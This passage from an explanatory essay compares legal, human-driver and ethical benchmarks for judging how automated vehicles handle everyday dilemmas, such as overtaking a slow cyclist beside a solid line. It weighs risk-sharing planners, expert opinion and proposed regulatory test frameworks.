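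The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo criticised the Munich planner soon after it appeared, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they argued that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Suryana and colleagues add that Kirchmair and Paulo found it unclear how the planner's designers had selected the principles and resolved conflicts between them. Geisslinger's general answer to such objections is that philosophers look for consistent theories, while engineers try to improve on what exists. On this view, the principles have to conflict because each is there to correct the others' mistakes. This is a fair defence of using several principles, but it makes their weights even more important. Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter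 Technico* that Paulo and Kirchmair have since written a book on how to regulate moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, in which they argue that the public has to make these decisions.

### No correct answer to check against

A developer can compare a predicted path with the cyclist's actual path, but no recording shows what a fair division of risk would have been. Geisslinger's simulations show that the planner moves harm from cyclists to its own vehicle, as its designers wanted, but they can't show whether it moves the right amount.

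Geisslinger and colleagues reply that perfect solutions will probably never exist, and that this shouldn't stop developers from including ethics in the software. They point out that human drivers mostly act on instinct in a crisis and don't weigh risks. Both points support building such a planner, but they are less helpful to an authority deciding whether one has passed.

Geisslinger suggests two ways to hold companies to account without forcing them to use a particular algorithm. Companies could disclose how their software handles ethical requirements, though this works only if people can interpret the software, which rules out a single large neural network. Or regulators could build a library of test scenarios in which the principles lead to different paths. In most of the 2,000 simulations the paths were similar, but in some they were more than 10 m apart after two seconds. Those scenarios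 would make good tests, but someone would still have to decide which path is acceptable.

Some choices are wrong under any reasonable set of weights, though, and a regulator could test for those. A vehicle should never choose a path that is more dangerous for everyone than an equally quick path that was available. A planner that used only the equality term would fail this test. In one of Geisslinger's examples, it would choose a path certain to cause two people the worst possible harm over one that exposed one of them to a 10% chance of a slight injury.

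## Where do the legal, behavioural and ethical benchmarks disagree?

The car behind the cyclist meets some benchmarks and fails others. The table shows the result under each benchmark for a cyclist riding at 12 mph beside a solid line, using the same invented risk figures as before.

| Benchmark | A: stay behind | B: pass with 0.5 m | C: pass with 1.5 m, over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| British traffic law | Lawful | Obeys the line, but may be careless driving | Offence |
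| Draft British safety principles | No clear breach | Fail | Fail |
| UN driver models | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Crash record | No verdict | No verdict unless the car hits someone | No verdict unless the car hits someone |
| Lowest total risk | Best (5 units) | Worst (12) | Second (6) |
| Lowest risk for the worst-off person | Second (4) | Worst (12) | Best (2) |
| Agent-Deed-Consequence model | Best (+2) | Worst (−3) | Second (+1) |

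Option B does badly on almost every benchmark, although a monitor that checked only the solid line would pass it. The main disagreement is between A and C. C is illegal because it crosses the solid line, however empty the road is. But C does better than A on the worst-off measure because it halves the cyclist's risk and shifts some of it to the oncoming driver and the passenger. A does better on total risk unless the delay counts for more than one unit. A also does better under the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, but mostly because the model scores breaking the law as a bad deed, so this result depends largely on the legal one.

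At 12 mph, the law contradicts some of the ethical models. If the cyclist slows to 10 mph and the road is clear, C becomes lawful. The law then permits both A and C and does not rank them, but a driving examiner would start to mark the car down for hesitating.

The UN models do not apply here because they cover only roads without cyclists, and only once a conflict has begun. Several of the other disagreements are also gaps in coverage rather than contradictions. When a driver cuts in, only that driver is at fault under traffic law, but the automated vehicle may also fall short of a reference driver model by braking too late. A vehicle can satisfy both benchmarks. A fleet can also have few crashes and stop for every school bus. But on a motorway where nearly everyone speeds, no vehicle can both obey the limit and drive like the people around it.

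### Comparing the benchmarks

| | Traffic law | Good human driver | Ethical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite verdict? | Usually, once someone has put numbers on the vague terms | Yes in a simulated conflict, less so in ordinary traffic | Always produces a ranking, but the weights can change it |
| Situations covered | Mostly ordinary driving | Mostly near-crashes | All three kinds, in principle |
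| Can an outsider check it? | Yes, from a recording and a map | Yes, if the model is public | Only with the risk estimates and weights |
| Who has authority to set it? | Legislatures and courts | Regulators, though companies build some of the models | Nobody so far |
| Easiest way to pass without driving well | Drive timidly | Copy the model's braking, even when it brakes for nothing | Adjust the risk estimates |

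Ethical models have the widest coverage, which matters because serious crashes can begin with ordinary choices. Veljko Dubljević, who helped to develop the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, says that accidents often stem from low-stakes decisions, such as a rolling stop or driving five miles an hour over the limit (NC State, 2025). But wide coverage is of little use if a model doesn't give a definite verdict. Under ISO 39003, an international standard on the ethics of automated vehicles, these vehicles should "show respect and kindness to other road users". Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) point out in *Being good (at driving)* that such principles are laudable but give engineers little practical guidance.

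The law has the best claim to authority because traffic rules have democratic approval, at least indirectly. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* objects to designing automated vehicles to imitate people, because the vehicles would systematically break whatever rules people break. A designer who lets cars speed because humans do has in effect repealed the speed limit. The same objection applies to a company that chooses its own ethical weights. Britain's draft principles also have a reasonable claim to authority, because Parliament required the minister to write them and *Automated vehicles* invited comments from anyone, with or without technical expertise.

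A manufacturer could game any of these tests. A car that never overtakes and creeps through junctions will break few specific rules. With an ethical model, the manufacturer can improve the score without changing how the car drives. If the car's software predicts that cyclists hardly ever swerve, the calculated risk of a close pass falls. Counts of hard braking have a similar flaw, and Fraade-Blanar and colleagues warn that insurers who base premiums on them could discourage braking that prevents crashes.

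### Is the law enough?

Gerdes and his collaborators at Ford think automated vehicles don't need a separate ethical model. D'Amato and colleagues argue that driving depends on a social contract about what road users owe each other, because everyone on a public road is exposed to everyone else's driving. Over more than a century, legislatures have written much of this contract into traffic codes, and courts have filled in gaps. The result reflects the balance between safety and mobility that society wants. On a social contract view of ethics, a driver's only ethical obligation is to fulfil the duties that the law defines. A vehicle that reliably takes reasonable care towards each road user therefore does all that ethics requires, with "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate".

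Law and observed driving together settle a great many cases. The law contains more detail than the traffic code suggests. The model code that American states adapt requires drivers to stay in one lane "as nearly as practicable", which is too vague to help a programmer much. But in *Leming v. Texas*, an appeal court explained that a driver may leave the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch, or a cyclist who has strayed from a cycle lane. Californian case law establishes that ordinary care can include swerving as well as braking. Where the law asks only for a "reasonable" gap, engineers can measure the gaps that good drivers leave.

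Traffic law doesn't settle every case, because it often permits several manoeuvres. Behind a cyclist at 10 mph, the car may wait or pass, and if it passes, it may leave 1.5 m or 2 m. Goodall's car stays in its lane and breaks no rule when it moves away from a lorry and towards a small car. Gerdes, in *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, accepts that this approach leaves "some freedom for variation across developers". That freedom is harmless if it affects only how gently the car brakes, but it matters a lot if one company's cars give cyclists less room than another's. D'Amato and colleagues' rule for such cases is to choose the manoeuvre that helps traffic move unless the risk is unreasonable. This preference is sensible, but the traffic code does not clearly state it.

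The law also varies from place to place. American states have their own traffic codes, and a state appeal court's ruling binds only that state. Few violations reach such a court, so many questions remain unanswered in every state. The Texan ruling on fallen branches offers only a hint to a developer working in Ohio. This variation is only an inconvenience for an authority approving a vehicle, since the authority applies its own law. It is a bigger problem for the claim that the law embodies the ethics of driving, because cyclists are equally vulnerable on both sides of a border. Defenders of that claim can reply that each society may choose its own balance between safety and mobility. That seems reasonable, but then the law shows what a society has accepted, which may not be a fair division of risk.

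The argument is weakest on how to share risk. A duty of care sets a minimum for each person, but above that minimum, traffic law doesn't settle whether a car should shift risk from a cyclist to an oncoming driver. D'Amato and colleagues see this as an advantage, because engineers never have to compare the worth of two people.

Yet their own principles include a position on sharing risk. If the car can avoid a fallen cyclist only by passing too close to an oncoming lorry, it has to stay in its lane and brake, even though it will hit the cyclist. American law doesn't clearly require this, since a court applying the necessity defence might excuse scraping the lorry to save a life. D'Amato and colleagues support their stricter rule with the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on individual rights. The rule may well be a good one, but it is an ethical choice that goes beyond the law.

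The argument therefore gives much better reason to think that an ethical model shouldn't override the law than that developers can do without such a model.

### Eighteen experts on a cyclist and a solid line

If the law settled such cases, we might expect people who work on automated vehicles to agree about them. Suryana and colleagues put almost the same case to 18 experts in a 2025 interview study of ethically ambiguous everyday driving. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel.

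The study builds on the idea of meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to relevant human reasons. The researchers first asked what a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legal compliance, fairness, efficiency, comfort and the environment. They then showed experts a video of an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting, and asked them to predict what would happen next and explain why. In the video, the car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed on a road with double solid lines, and the opposite lane is empty for the moment.

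People who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety, while those who expected it to overtake gave a wider range of reasons, such as the passenger's meeting and the frustration of drivers behind. One pointed out that British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist who is moving slowly enough.

Some experts also volunteered what the car *should* do. Only one wanted it to stay behind, the only expert with a background in the law on automated vehicles. At least six wanted it to overtake. They argued that waiting would disrupt traffic and could create risks, and some added that a car following close behind makes a cyclist uncomfortable, even though option A seems considerate. Experts cited safety both as a reason to avoid a risky manoeuvre and as a reason to keep traffic flowing.

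From these answers, Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines:

- safety always comes first
- if strict compliance gets in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the vehicle should do what is practical, provided that safety is fully maintained
- obeying the law remains the default, with carefully limited exceptions when it conflicts with more important values

Under these guidelines, the car could choose option C at 12 mph if the opposite lane was empty. D'Amato and colleagues would forbid this, since no collision is imminent. The guidelines are also more permissive than the European expert group, which would excuse a breach for safety but not for convenience. A strict reading of "fully maintained" would rule out most of the exceptions that the guidelines are meant to allow, because crossing the line nearly always adds a little risk for someone who may come round the next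 bend.

The study is good evidence that informed people disagree, but weak evidence of how many hold each view. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and through referrals. Most of the questions were about what the car would do, so the views on what it should do come only from experts who volunteered them. Five experts predicted that a human driver would take over and overtake, which can't happen in a driverless taxi. The paper also describes one expert as favouring strict rule-following on principle, but lists the same person among those who wanted the car to overtake. Suryana and colleagues also asked the experts to rank options A, B and C, but have left those answers for later work. The rankings would be more useful here than the predictions.

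### Three proposals for a combined standard

Driving examiners presume that people who pass the test have enough common sense to handle situations it didn't include. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) argue in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* that automated vehicles don't get this presumption and probably shouldn't. They want authorities to test common sense as part of testing the rules of the road, with the aim of making driving safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable (SPRUCE). According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas*, both passengers and other road users must be able to expect such driving before the vehicles can win approval and customers.

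These criteria clearly count against option B, which is neither safe nor comfortable for the cyclist. They are less helpful for choosing between the other two options. Staying behind is predictable and easy to explain, while crossing the line is more comfortable for the passenger and, to many people, more reasonable. A tester would have to decide which of these qualities matter more. The list is useful for deciding what to test, but it needs thresholds before a tester can use it to fail a vehicle.

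Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, most of whom work at Waymo, look for such standards in what road users expect of each other. They call good driving in this sense "Drivership". Their opening example is the first person known to have died in an American car crash. In September 1899, Henry Bliss got off a streetcar in New York and a car hit him. A parked truck had forced the car to pass unusually close to the streetcar. The city had no traffic code until 1903, so the driver had broken no traffic law, and he was acquitted of manslaughter. But a careful driver might well have slowed where passengers were likely to step out.

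Drivership distinguishes three kinds of expectation, which a minor collision on a freeway can illustrate:

| Expectation | Meaning | After a minor freeway collision |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | what drivers will do | one of them drives off |
| Normative | what drivers ought to do | both pull over onto the shoulder |
| Furtherance | what would improve the roads | both leave at the next exit, to avoid causing a second crash |

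Good driving means meeting society's widely shared expectations of how vehicles should be driven, as far as feasible. For example, an average car needs about 132 feet to stop from 60 mph and the record is 86 feet, so nobody can reasonably expect a car to stop in 75 feet.

Typical driving makes a poor pass mark because people expect other drivers to speed but don't think they should. On traffic rules, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues reject the human violation rate as too lax. They also reject requiring a perfect record, because a vehicle may have to break a rule in an emergency or when a police officer directs it to. They suggest testing the vehicle in set scenarios, then monitoring it on the road to check that specified events stay acceptably rare. Illegally passing a stopped school bus would be an obvious event to include.

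It is hard to find out what society expects. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues list sources that range from regulations to casual conversations, and acknowledge that no single one is enough. People at the British government's workshops disagreed, for example, about crossing road markings. Without a shared expectation, Drivership provides no clear basis for judging option C. It would also be uncomfortable to leave a company to interpret the public expectations that its own cars have to meet.

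The third proposal, from Imperial College London, is closer to a marking scheme. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, object that simulation tests mostly measure how well a vehicle avoids collisions. A vehicle that gets through a busy car park without a collision but stops across two bays would do well on such a test, even though it hasn't driven competently.

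The framework is a large grid. Each row is something a vehicle must be able to do in a type of scenario, such as responding to members of the public who are directing traffic after a crash. The columns are ten traits of a careful and competent driver: awareness, discernment, adaptability, patience, anticipation, caution, roadmanship, responsiveness, communication and coordination. Each cell contains measurements and a threshold. In the crash example, the awareness cell might measure how quickly the vehicle detects the people directing traffic, and the caution cell how much distance it keeps from them. The results add up to a score for each scenario and then to an overall score for the vehicle.

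The measurements don't depend on how the software works, so an authority could apply the same grid to any company's vehicle, before approval and afterwards. An outsider can record a vehicle's path, but detection times would have to come from the vehicle's own data. Under the grid, a vehicle would also gain credit for waiting patiently behind a cyclist and could lose some for waiting too long.

However, Reddy and colleagues have not yet tested the framework, even in simulation. They want to take the thresholds from data on "optimal driving", so somebody has to decide which drivers are optimal before anyone can use the grid to identify good driving. With a single overall score, excellent parking could also make up for poor caution around cyclists, unless the vehicle has to reach the threshold in every cell.

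### Law first, then ethics

The benchmarks can also be combined in layers. The planner generates possible manoeuvres, legal limits remove some of them, and an ethical score ranks the rest. This seems to use each benchmark for what it does best, since the ethical score can't override the law. At 10 mph, if the risks are much the same as before and a minimum gap of 1.5 m removes option B, the score is used to choose between waiting and crossing the line, both of which are lawful.

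At 12 mph, the legal layer can lead the car to choose the more dangerous way to pass. Suppose the layer contains the ban on crossing the line but not the 1.5 m gap, which is only advice. It removes option C and leaves A, staying behind the cyclist, and B, squeezing past. A scores 5 units of risk plus the delay, and B scores 12, so the car squeezes past once the delay is worth more than 7 units. At the American values used earlier, that takes about ten miles behind the bicycle if only the passenger's time counts, or about two if four drivers queuing behind count as well. Without the legal layer, the car would never have chosen B, because C has half B's risk and no delay.

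Adding the 1.5 m gap to the legal layer fixes this example, but it leaves only A, so the ethical score no longer affects the choice. The designer also has to notice every such omission in the law in advance.

Sometimes the legal layer rules out every manoeuvre. A car overtaking a lorry at the speed limit, for example, may have no lawful way to avoid oncoming traffic. The planner therefore needs a set order for relaxing its requirements.

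D'Amato and colleagues supply one. Their planner draws three boundaries around the car. The outer one marks where other road users could force it into an uncomfortable manoeuvre, the middle one is the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care, and the inner one is the car's own outline plus a margin for sensor error. In ordinary traffic, the planner keeps everyone outside the outer two boundaries and obeys the traffic code. As a situation gets worse, it gives up its requirements in this order:

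1. a comfortable ride
2. the duty-of-care distance to the person or object that the car is in danger of hitting
3. the traffic code, but only to avoid an imminent collision, and only if the car can get back to lawful driving or a safe state by the end of the planned path

The car always keeps the duty-of-care distance to everyone else. If no path meets even these terms, it brakes and steers as hard as it can within that limit to soften the collision. The order is clear enough for an engineer to program and a regulator to read. But it is also a moral ranking, so part of this design's ethics is in the layer that was supposed to contain only law.

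Uncertainty causes a further problem, because a legal filter requires a yes or a no, while sensors provide probabilities. If the car is 70% sure that the cyclist is doing 10 mph or less, someone has to decide whether option C stays on the list. Demanding 99% certainty would mean waiting behind many cyclists whom the car could lawfully pass, while accepting 51% would mean many illegal passes. Choosing between those errors is a judgement about risk that has to be made before the ethical score is applied.

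The design also assumes that the planner produces several manoeuvres to choose from. A single neural network that learned by copying human drivers may produce only one. A separate program could still block an illegal path, but there would be no alternatives to rank. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* proposes training such systems to drive as someone with practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek) would. This could improve their judgement in everyday traffic, but outsiders would find ethics learned in training much harder to inspect than a list of weights.

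A limit on the risk to any one person, like the maximum in the Munich planner, would prevent the worst of these results if the planner applied it before the legal layer. With a limit of 10 units, the planner first rules out the close pass, then rules out option C because of the solid line, and the car stays behind the cyclist however long the queue gets. Someone would still have to set the limit, but that should be easier than agreeing on a full set of ethical weights, because the limit only has to exclude manoeuvres that are clearly too dangerous.
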